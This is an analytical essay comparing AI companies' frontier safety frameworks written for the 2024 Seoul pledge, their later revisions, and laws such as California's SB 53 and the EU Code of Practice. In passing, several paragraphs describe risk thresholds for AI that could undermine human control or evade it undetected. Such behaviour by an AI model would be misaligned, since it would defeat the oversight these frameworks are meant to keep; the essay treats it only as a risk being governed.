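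A company also had little reason to fear that people would notice a thin framework. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the pledge, called it more real than almost any other commitment the companies could have made, but complained that people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks said or whether companies followed them. According to the post, people mostly noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and that other companies didn't. If so, a company could get most of the credit just for having a framework, and improving it would add very little.

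xAI fits this explanation well, since it met the deadline with a draft whose thresholds were only examples. But several companies did less than the minimum. The first frameworks of xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere lacked even the halting conditions that the pledge called for, although a vague sentence about halting would have cost them almost nothing. G42, on the other hand, promised annual external audits, which the pledge didn't require. The deadline companies' scores range from 8% to 24%, and a date and a text that they all shared can't explain those differences.

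Naver and Magic also make it harder to argue that the deadline explains the thin frameworks. Neither was rushing to meet it, but they scored only 10% and 11%. This shows that a company can write a thin framework without a deadline, though two examples can't rule out that the deadline affected the other companies.

Selection may explain more of the difference. Nobody had to publish a framework in 2023, so the companies that did were probably the ones that took these risks most seriously, or whose models were closest to being dangerous. The scores give less support to the second possibility. Stelling and colleagues count Meta and xAI among the five leaders in model capabilities, and those two average 18.5%, compared with 16.8% for the other five deadline companies. Google DeepMind is also a leader and published early, but scored only 20%.

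Business models explain some of the differences in particular parts of the frameworks, such as Cohere's focus on its business customers and the cloud companies' strength on security. Many safeguards against misuse are also of little use to Meta when it publishes a model's weights, because it can't monitor the users. But business models don't explain weak governance well, because any company can appoint a risk officer or commission an audit.

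The later companies also had help that should have made their frameworks better, which makes their lower scores harder to attribute to inexperience. They could copy from three published examples and METR's list of common elements. The Frontier Model Forum had written guidance on what a framework should contain, and its members Amazon, Meta and Microsoft scored 19% on average, compared with 16% for the other four deadline companies. G42 had direct help from SaferAI and scored about 8 points above the average of the other six, though SaferAI's researchers also did the scoring.

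### The same companies were already ahead

The companies' records from before the deadline help test the selection explanation. In autumn 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Britain's Technology Secretary asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The request covered nine areas, including security for model weights, misuse, and "responsible capability scaling", the approach behind the frameworks. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) links to answers from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

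The UK government's 2023 enquiry about AI safety policies also had a deadline, and companies had much less time to meet it than they later had for the Seoul pledge. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) reproduces answers the company sent by letter on 5 October, sixteen days after it published its first framework. The government released the companies' policies on 27 October, along with its own list of 42 good practices.

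Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues then graded six of the seven companies, leaving out Inflection. Their group of 15 researchers gave each company two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met and none for each it failed to meet. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score. Scores ranged from 48% of the available points for Meta to 82% for Anthropic.

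The review was quick, and the companies may not have seen the full list of practices before they answered. Anthropic also benefited from being the only company with a published framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind lost points for not having published one but still scored far above Amazon and Meta.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, was harsher but saw a similar spread. Its *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) found none of the policies "close to adequate" but some "importantly better than others". It also criticised the government for not asking for independent risk assessments.

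The White House commitments of 2023 are a second comparison. Companies made eight promises about safety, security and public trust, but the White House set up no way to monitor them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside testers to attack its models. It scores 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024, just before the deadline frameworks appeared. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

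Six companies took part in both exercises and later published frameworks:

| Company | UK request (October 2023) | White House commitments (end of 2024) | Framework score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 80% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 83% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind (Google for the White House) | 75% | 77% | 20% |
| **Pre-pledge average** | **77%** | **80%** | **29%** |
| Microsoft | 75% | 73% | 18% |
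| Amazon | 58% | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 48% | 67% | 21% |
| **Average of these three deadline companies** | **60%** | **69%** | **19%** |

The pre-pledge companies lead by 17 points on the UK request and 11 on the White House commitments. This gap existed more than a year before February 2025. In both cases, all six companies had answered the same questions or made the same promises at the same time, so a later deadline can't explain why Amazon and Meta did worse.

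The deadline may still have had some effect. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together scored 78% as much as the pre-pledge companies on the UK request and 86% as much on the White House commitments, but only about two-thirds as much on their frameworks. The scales differ too much to attribute the larger gap on frameworks to the deadline, especially since SaferAI marked everyone much more severely. The White House scores may also favour the pre-pledge companies slightly, because Wang and colleagues counted safety frameworks as evidence and only those three of the six companies had published one.

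Microsoft fits the selection explanation least well. In 2023 it scored as high as Google DeepMind and slightly above OpenAI, but its framework scored 15 points below OpenAI's. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, Microsoft lost points in 2023 mainly on responsible capability scaling, where it referred to the policy OpenAI was still writing. Microsoft seems to have had good general safety practices but little of its own to say about thresholds, which matter much more in a framework.

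### Signing early or being a certain kind of company

Wang and colleagues also compared companies by when they signed the White House commitments. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Apple, which signed in July 2024, scored 13.3%. Similarly, the companies that published frameworks first scored higher on average.

The early signatories' head start of about two months is unlikely to explain the 24-point difference, since both of the 2023 groups had over 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the first group's ordinary business practices were closer to the commitments.

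Inflection's score supports that view. The July group consisted of Inflection and six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024. The Forum members averaged 74.4%, and all the other companies averaged 40.7%. Inflection signed on the same day as the Forum members but scored only 36.7%, below the average for companies that signed in September, so signing early was evidently not enough to produce a high score. Inflection is only one company, though, and an unusual one, because Microsoft had hired much of its staff in early 2024.

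The commitments also suited some companies better than others. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but some of them hardly develop models. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments write commitments for particular kinds of company and specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. The Seoul pledge improved on the White House commitments in one respect, by requiring each company to publish a document by a certain date, but its requirements were much the same for NVIDIA as for OpenAI.

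Eight companies have both a White House score and a framework score. OpenAI and Anthropic lead both rankings, NVIDIA and Cohere come last in both, and the rank correlation is about 0.86 (1 would mean an identical order). Most of the White House indicators cover other matters, such as watermarks, bug bounties and protecting children. A company's framework therefore seems to reflect how it handles safety promises in general, which changes slowly.

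### Google DeepMind before and after

Selection is always a possible explanation for differences between companies' frameworks. Google DeepMind published one version of its framework just before the pledge and another just before the deadline, so comparing the two shows what changed within a single company.

The post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* pointed out that the first version of Google DeepMind's framework used the word "aim" a lot, even about its testing schedule, and never used "commit". It suggested that the company might have rushed the document to have something to show in Seoul.

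A senior Google DeepMind employee replied in the comments that the company wanted to try the framework out before making promises, because the science was at an early stage. The company was already testing for dangerous capabilities and had published results for its Gemini 1.5 model. The employee was also glad that Google's leaders took commitments seriously and thought carefully about which to make. This is a fair point about thin frameworks in general, because a company that means to keep its promises may make fewer of them than one that doesn't. However, outsiders can't tell which kind of company wrote a framework by reading it.

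The second version was stronger in some ways and weaker in others:

| Subject | Version 1.0 (17 May 2024) | Version 2.0 (4 February 2025) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Five steps, without matching them to thresholds | A recommended level for each misuse threshold | Stronger |
| Public release | Four steps of safeguards, without matching them to thresholds | For misuse thresholds, only after a governance body accepts a written safety case | Stronger |
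| AI that undermines human control | Possible future work | Two thresholds, with monitoring at the first | Stronger |
| Governance | No section | Three councils that may approve response plans | Stronger |
| Testing | Aim to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | "Regularly" | Weaker |
| Safeguards not ready in time | "Would" pause or take other steps to keep the model below the threshold | "May" pause | Weaker |
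| Other companies | No condition | Adoption may depend on what they do | Weaker |

The most important improvement is the rule about public release. A safety case is an argument, with evidence, that the company has reduced a model's risks to an appropriate level. In the first version, a safety case was one of several options Google DeepMind could choose for a dangerous model. The second version required one for every model that reached a misuse threshold, and the company could not make the model generally available until the appropriate body had accepted the safety case.

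The second version of Google DeepMind's framework was also the first to match thresholds to security levels, which made its security requirements clearer but not necessarily stricter. It recommended only the second of RAND's five security levels for biological and cyber threats. In the first version, even the lowest step above normal industry practice corresponded roughly to RAND's third level. The two versions cite different RAND documents, so the levels may not correspond exactly.

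Dropping the fixed testing interval matters less than it seems, because Google had never promised to keep to it. Google still planned to set alert thresholds low enough to catch a dangerous ability before the next round of tests. But without a stated interval, outsiders can no longer tell when a test is late.

Google DeepMind's second version has more substance because readers can tell roughly what protection each misuse threshold calls for, but it drops some of the company's firmest language. The Seoul pledge may have encouraged both the additions and the cuts. It included assigning responsibilities and explaining safeguards, which Google DeepMind now did, but not a fixed testing interval. The weaker wording on pausing is harder to reconcile with the pledge, which included a promise to stop.

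Several things besides the deadline could explain Google DeepMind's revision. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) credits the company's work with outside experts and its experience of applying the first version to models such as Gemini 2.0. The company thanked only METR among outside organisations in 2024, but thanked seven in 2025, including Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the UK AI Safety Institute. It also called the Seoul pledge an important step and hoped that its new framework would contribute to further progress. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) also linked the announcement to the Paris summit.

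Google DeepMind might well have revised its framework around February 2025 even without the deadline, since it had planned from the start to put the framework into practice by early 2025. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) dates the next versions to September 2025 and April 2026, so the February 2025 version fits the company's pattern of publishing a new one every seven to nine months. The case is also a weak test of the deadline's effect because the first version, too, came out just before a summit. It does show that a company can publish in the week before a deadline and still improve its framework.

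### What the average hides

Nine of the twelve companies had no framework before the pledge. If a missing framework counts as zero, the average score across all twelve rises from 7% to 19%. A critic of the pledge could correctly say that average quality fell as frameworks spread, from 29% when only the three pre-pledge companies had them to 19% with all twelve, but that comparison leaves out the companies that started with none.

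| Companies counted | With the three pre-pledge frameworks only | With all twelve frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Those with a framework | 29% (87 ÷ 3) | 19% (229 ÷ 12) |
| All twelve eventual publishers | 7% (87 ÷ 12) | 19% (229 ÷ 12) |
| All twenty signatories | 4% (87 ÷ 20) | 11% (229 ÷ 20) |

The first row shows how good a typical framework is. The second shows how much these companies have promised in total, which is closer to what a government would want to know. The last row adds the eight signatories without a framework for severe risks, and the average still almost triples.

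These figures describe the effect of the pledge only if the nine later companies would have published nothing without it. That assumption is wrong for at least one of them, Magic, which published before it signed. But there is some evidence that others needed the pledge. In October 2023, five of the companies that Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues graded had no published framework, although the British government had just asked for one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already working on theirs and published them within seven months. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published no framework until the deadline.

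According to the post criticising the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, Meta had nothing like a framework in May 2024. Microsoft said it had defined capability thresholds with OpenAI for reviewing models before release, but hadn't explained what they were. A general request from a government had apparently been enough to get companies to publish if they were already writing a framework, while the others published only after promising to do so by a certain date.

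Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and G42 might still have published by early 2025 without the pledge. In that case, the pledge would account for only four frameworks, those of Naver, xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere. Their scores total 50 points, which would raise the average across the twelve companies by about 4 points instead of 12.

Even this smaller gain would disappear only if the deadline had made the frameworks much worse. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and G42 now average about 20%. To cancel out the 50 points, they would have had to average about 33%, as much as OpenAI scored, if they had written their frameworks without the deadline. That seems unlikely, given how Amazon and Meta did on the UK request.

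The calculation has other weaknesses:

- A company without a framework isn't a company without safety measures. Meta was already testing Llama 3 for some dangerous capabilities before the pledge, and Microsoft had a joint safety board with OpenAI. Counting them as zero exaggerates what they gained by publishing.
- A score isn't an amount of safety. Two frameworks that score 10% may be worth much less than one that scores 20%, and a very thin one may be worth nothing. If only frameworks above 20% had any value, the nine later companies would have added just two, from G42 and Meta.
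- Every company counts equally, although a weak framework matters more at a company whose models are close to being dangerous. On that view the frameworks from Meta and xAI were probably the pledge's most important results, and Cohere's matters less.
- The pre-pledge companies' scores include changes they made after the pledge.

Laws passed since then would also have eventually required some of the nine companies to publish, so the pledge may only have made them publish sooner.

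### The signatories without a framework

Eight of the pledge's twenty signatories did not produce a framework for severe risks. IBM and Samsung published substitutes, which may be reasonable for companies that don't build the most capable models, but these weren't what the two companies had promised.

METR lists the other six as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Stelling and colleagues named the same six in their 2026 revision. MiniMax and 01.AI signed too late to write much for the Paris summit, but they have had plenty of time since. Inflection answered the British government's request in 2023, so it already had at least some written policies.

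The records conflict on whether Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) describes its framework as published and partly implemented. But the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) said in July 2026 that the company "has no published framework" and urged it to publish one. The later statement agrees with METR and is more likely to be right. The institute collects some of its information through a company survey, which might explain the earlier entry.

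In July 2026, Mistral still hadn't published a full safety framework, more than two years after signing the pledge and almost a year and a half after the deadline. The institute's reviewers gave it an F for safety frameworks, ranked it last of nine companies overall and recommended that it publish one.

Signing the pledge seems to have made no difference to whether Chinese companies published safety frameworks. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed, Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't, and none of the five has published one. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Zhipu's grade mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and criticised the company for deferring to its government on the most extreme risks. A company that answers to regulators in Beijing may feel little pressure to keep a promise to Britain and South Korea.

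Companies that publish nothing also avoid some of the criticism. Cohere is last in SaferAI's ranking with 8%, while Mistral doesn't appear because the researchers had no document to score. A reader who saw only this ranking could conclude that Cohere had done worse than any other signatory. The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem by grading companies whether or not they have a framework.

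### Is a weak framework better than none?

Tyler Johnston, who built the Midas Project's tracker, had hoped for much better compliance and much better frameworks than the companies had produced by the opening day of the Paris summit. Supporters of the frameworks had expected companies to compete to be the safest, to attract staff and win public trust, but Johnston saw little urgency or rigour. Others had hoped that companies would try out different rules and that governments would turn the best into law. Johnston thought the companies differed mostly in how vague they could be while claiming to manage risks.

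The blog post *On the UK Summit* takes the opposite view of the earlier policies that companies published before Bletchley. It welcomed responses from all the biggest developers, "even Meta", because people could now examine the answers, see which companies were being responsible, and push for improvements or government action. On this view, even a bad policy is useful because it gives critics something definite to criticise.

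xAI's draft supports that argument. Weak as it was, it let Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's example thresholds for cyber capabilities, as well as that xAI hadn't shared the test results it had promised. If xAI had written nothing, the same release would have broken no promise of its own.

But this works only if somebody reads the document and the company cares about the criticism. Otherwise a thin framework can make the public less safe by persuading people that a company has a risk under control when it doesn't. Jimmy Pham of The Midas Project warned about companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they don't keep. Governments can make this worse if they treat publication as success, because a company that has already been credited has less reason to improve its framework.

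Each view is right about different companies. Microsoft and G42 made promises specific enough for critics to use, and the public is better off with those frameworks than without them. Cohere's framework contains so little about severe risks that readers mainly learn what the company has decided not to cover. Even that is more than they can learn from Mistral, as long as nobody takes the framework's existence as a sign that Cohere has prepared for those risks.

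## Later revisions and frameworks required by law

Several companies have revised their frameworks since the February 2025 deadline, and governments have started to require frameworks by law. Researchers can now check whether the gap between earlier and later frameworks lasted, and whether a legal deadline produces fuller documents than a diplomatic one.

| Revision | Date | Added or tightened | Removed or loosened |
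|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | More exact threshold for AI self-improvement; safeguards for models used inside the company | Nuclear and radiological thresholds; persuasion; ban on deploying above "medium" risk |
| xAI, final version | 20 August 2025 | Two numerical limits on model behaviour | Example scores for biology tests; many firm verbs |
| Google DeepMind, versions 3.0 and 3.1 | September 2025 and 17 April 2026 | Harmful manipulation; high-risk use inside the company | Names of the councils that review risks |
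| Anthropic, version 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Regular risk reports; some outside review of their substance | Unconditional promise to pause; promise to delete model weights |
| Meta, version 2 | 7 April 2026 | Loss of control; named decision-makers; reports on each release | The words "we will stop development" |

### The early companies' revisions

OpenAI replaced its four risk scores with two thresholds, "high" and "critical". Some of the new wording is more exact. A model reaches "critical" for self-improvement if, for example, it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

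The rule for less dangerous models became harder to check. The Beta barred deployment above "medium" risk, while version 2 lets OpenAI deploy a "high" model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this as a stronger requirement, but a forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, disagrees. It calls the new structure more sensible but says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards hardly specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

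OpenAI also narrowed its list of risks. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research subjects and argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced, noting that the Beta's critical threshold had covered content that could persuade almost anyone.

OpenAI credits Meta's framework, then about two months old, with helping inform its criteria for which risks to track. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A framework written for the deadline therefore influenced the revision of one of the three that predated the pledge, which suggests that the later companies did more than copy.

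Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers in version 3.0. Version 3.1 also has a lower set of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, and applies some safeguards to risky use inside the company. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index thought Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier promises to pause. Most of that retreat had happened by the Paris summit, when version 2.0 changed "would" to "may".

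Anthropic made the largest change. In earlier versions of its framework, it promised adequate safeguards whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. For example, Anthropic recommends security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels for models that could help expert teams create new biological weapons. For its own models of this kind, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more uses.

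Anthropic now promises to delay a model in two situations, both of which concern models able to compress two years of AI progress into one:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

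The most likely situation is probably a third one, in which the race is close and at least one company is careless. Anthropic argues that pausing in such a race could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be correct, but the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic had signed, included a promise to stop that made no exception for a close race.

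In return, outsiders learn more about what Anthropic does. Every three to six months, it will publish a report on the risks of its models and whether it thinks the benefits justify them. If a report covers a model as capable as those described above and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish anything except confidential information. This goes further than the annual review of procedure, which Anthropic has kept.

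The Centre for the Governance of AI takes a mildly favourable view of the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain promises it won't honour, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Both points are reasonable. A promise that a company would break under pressure gives the public false assurance. But Anthropic's promise to pause was among the firmest in any framework, and the company withdrew it once it thought having to pause alone was likely enough to prepare for. This is a reason to discount similar promises in other voluntary frameworks too.

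### xAI's numbers and Meta's second version

xAI's final framework replaced the draft's example scores for biology tests with two limits, one on answering restricted questions and one on lying. METR is therefore right that the framework heavily emphasises quantitative benchmarks, and SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) is also right that xAI dropped the specific thresholds in its draft.

xAI's framework is quantitative but still thin. The new limits concern how a model behaves with its safeguards in place, while most of the old scores concerned its knowledge. A model could stay within both limits and still be very dangerous if someone stole its weights and removed its safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, xAI also connects neither limit to a particular threat or to any safeguard that would follow if a model exceeded it. xAI allows for releasing a model that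 does badly, because the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark".

Meta's revision is better than the reviewers' criticism suggests. They listed Meta among the companies that had weakened their promises to pause, and Meta did remove the sentence "we will stop development". But under the revised document, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta must still stop work on a critical model unless it has tested safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate" or lower. The summary table is weaker, requiring only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels".

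Meta also made the critical threshold easier to reach. Previously, a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Now it is also critical if continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. For cyberattacks, Meta now compares the cost and time with what would be feasible without frontier AI, so a rival's model no longer raises the baseline. These changes fix much of what critics disliked about the original clause.

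The additions on governance are also substantial. The second version gives the decisions to a Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk, where the first referred to "a leadership team". Meta promises a report with each major release, covering its test results, safeguards and reasons for deploying the model. It will also assess the risks of using models internally and, "as appropriate", send summaries to the authorities.

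Some of the original weaknesses remain. Meta still limits security for critical models to what is "commercially practicable", gives no test scores for its chemical and biological thresholds, and describes no audit.

### Did the two groups converge?

The Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks suggest that the early companies are still ahead. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, compared with a C- for Meta and a D for xAI. On the institute's numerical scale, the early companies lead by about one full grade on average. But Meta is only a third of a grade behind Google DeepMind, and most of the gap is due to xAI.

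The index doesn't grade G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon or NVIDIA, the other five companies that wrote frameworks for the deadline. Axios also notes that its panel includes several researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI, who might be expected to judge harshly any weakening of a promise to pause. But readers can check the changes in wording themselves, and Meta's case shows why that is worth doing.

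The groups' promises to stop have become more similar, mainly because those in the early frameworks became weaker. Anthropic's promise now depends on its competitors, and Google DeepMind's had become optional by February 2025. Meta's current wording is firmer than either. OpenAI kept its rule on halting development, but its safeguards can now depend partly on what other developers release. The reviewers called this pattern a "moving goalpost".

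OpenAI's clause at least limits when the company can adjust its safeguards in response to another company's model. The overall risk of severe harm must not rise, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other company's. Companies could still weaken their safeguards in response to one another under this rule, but each reduction would be smaller and easier to notice.

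Some of the loss of precision came before the deadline. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its original autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint", so that reaching it would lead to further testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that abilities at that level didn't justify the stronger standard. The change may well have been a sensible correction, but it also removed one of the few exact tests in any framework.

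Meta narrowed the gap in risk coverage and governance by improving its own framework. It now covers loss of control. It also names the people who make decisions, which Google DeepMind's current version doesn't do.

### How the laws compare with the Seoul text

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has very similar requirements. The European Union's Code of Practice is a set of commitments that companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

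| Subject | Seoul pledge | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Levels of intolerable risk, worded so that someone can assess a breach | How the company sets and assesses its own thresholds | Measurable tiers of risk, including at least one the model hasn't reached |
| Safeguards | How the company will keep risks below its thresholds | How the company applies safeguards in response to its assessments | Appropriate safeguards throughout a model's life; a security goal that names the attackers |
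| Decisions | No development or deployment if safeguards can't control the risk | A review of risks and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Development, release and use only if the company finds the risk acceptable |
| Governance | Roles, responsibilities and enough resources | Internal practices that ensure the company follows its framework | Responsibilities at every level, an oversight body and someone to provide assurance |

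SB 53 requires less than the Seoul pledge in several respects. In METR's quotation of the law, a framework must describe how the company "approaches" each subject. The law lets the company set the thresholds and has no equivalent of the pledge's promise to stop.

The law's advantage is that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The fine is small for a company that spends billions on its models, but a violation could also bring bad publicity and attention from regulators.

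SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make fewer specific ones. A promise of "appropriate" security is much harder to break than a promise to encrypt model weights.

The EU Code deals with this problem better because it sets standards for the content of frameworks. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers, justify them and allow a margin for error. They must also base development and release decisions on whether the risk is acceptable. Each company still decides what is acceptable, as under the Seoul pledge, but must explain that decision to a regulator.

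The Code is also much more demanding on governance than the pledge. It calls for oversight by a board committee or another suitable independent body, and for someone such as a head of internal audit to check the company's procedures. Oversight and internal checks were among the weakest parts of the frameworks published for the deadline. Illinois has since passed a law, SB 315, requiring an annual third-party audit. G42 was the only deadline company that had voluntarily promised one.

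The American laws are modest partly because stricter proposals failed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and then convened a working group to develop a policy for frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly found that across US states up to June 2026, the most demanding bills made little progress, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. Legislators thus adopted the form of framework that companies had developed and left companies much of the freedom it gave them.

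### Frameworks written to comply

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Stelling and colleagues judged the framework less comprehensive than the company's voluntary policy.

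Anthropic's compliance framework covers a wider range of risks than version 3.0 of its voluntary policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, the framework has two tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation, and sabotage or loss of control. It also defines harm more broadly, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the voluntary policy uses "catastrophic" for harms such as threats to human existence. But the compliance framework applies mainly to models Anthropic has released, and only to some internal uses.

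OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with a document for both SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) says that its voluntary framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires. Because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reuses so much of the voluntary text, a comparison shows clearly what changed:

| Subject | Voluntary framework, version 2 | Framework for the law |
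|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
| Risks with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Top biological threshold | A highly dangerous new threat, or a model that can make a biological threat without human help | The same |
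| Response at the top threshold | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment, and by implication no further development, unless the remaining risk is acceptable |

OpenAI lowered the amount of harm that counts as severe but kept its biological thresholds almost word for word. The legal definition therefore seems to have changed how OpenAI describes the risk more than when it would act.

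The main addition is three tiers for loss of control, which the voluntary framework mostly leaves to research. At the highest tier, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can evade human control without being reliably detected. OpenAI calls most of this work exploratory. Still, loss of control was one of the largest gaps in the frameworks written for the Seoul deadline, and the legal deadline appears to have done more than the Seoul one to fill it.

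Neither company published the numbers behind its tiers. OpenAI calls its cyber thresholds "measurable", but describes them in words, such as automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It also refers to test scores, set in advance, that would suggest a model had reached a new tier, but doesn't publish them. Readers of the public document therefore can't check such a threshold, though an EU regulator might be able to by asking for the scores.

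### Are enforceable promises more cautious?

A likely explanation for the thinner parts of these documents is that lawyers don't want a company to promise more than the law demands. OpenAI's two texts fit this well. Its voluntary framework explicitly promises to halt development, a promise that would mainly damage the company's reputation if broken. That explicit promise is missing from the framework OpenAI wrote to meet what it calls "baseline legal requirements".

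Anthropic kept its documents separate for a similar reason. Its voluntary policy describes what Anthropic believes best practice should be, even where it goes beyond or differs from the law. In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their commitments. Two months later, it openly abandoned its own unconditional promise to pause. That promise was part of the voluntary policy, so SB 53 probably had little bearing on it.

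Fear of enforcement does not fully explain the caution, because it would be expected to leave voluntary promises firm, and Anthropic weakened one of the firmest, giving competition as the reason. Anthropic's voluntary policy is now more permissive than its compliance framework in one respect. Under the policy, Anthropic can justify going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those from competitors' models, whereas under the compliance framework, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, Anthropic judges the remaining risk by the scale and probability of harm.

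The differences also have more ordinary explanations. OpenAI describes its document as the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU Code, so regulators may receive details that the public doesn't. A company with a detailed voluntary policy also has little reason to repeat all of it in a compliance document. The compliance documents are therefore better evidence of what companies will promise the public under a legal duty than of everything regulators can demand.
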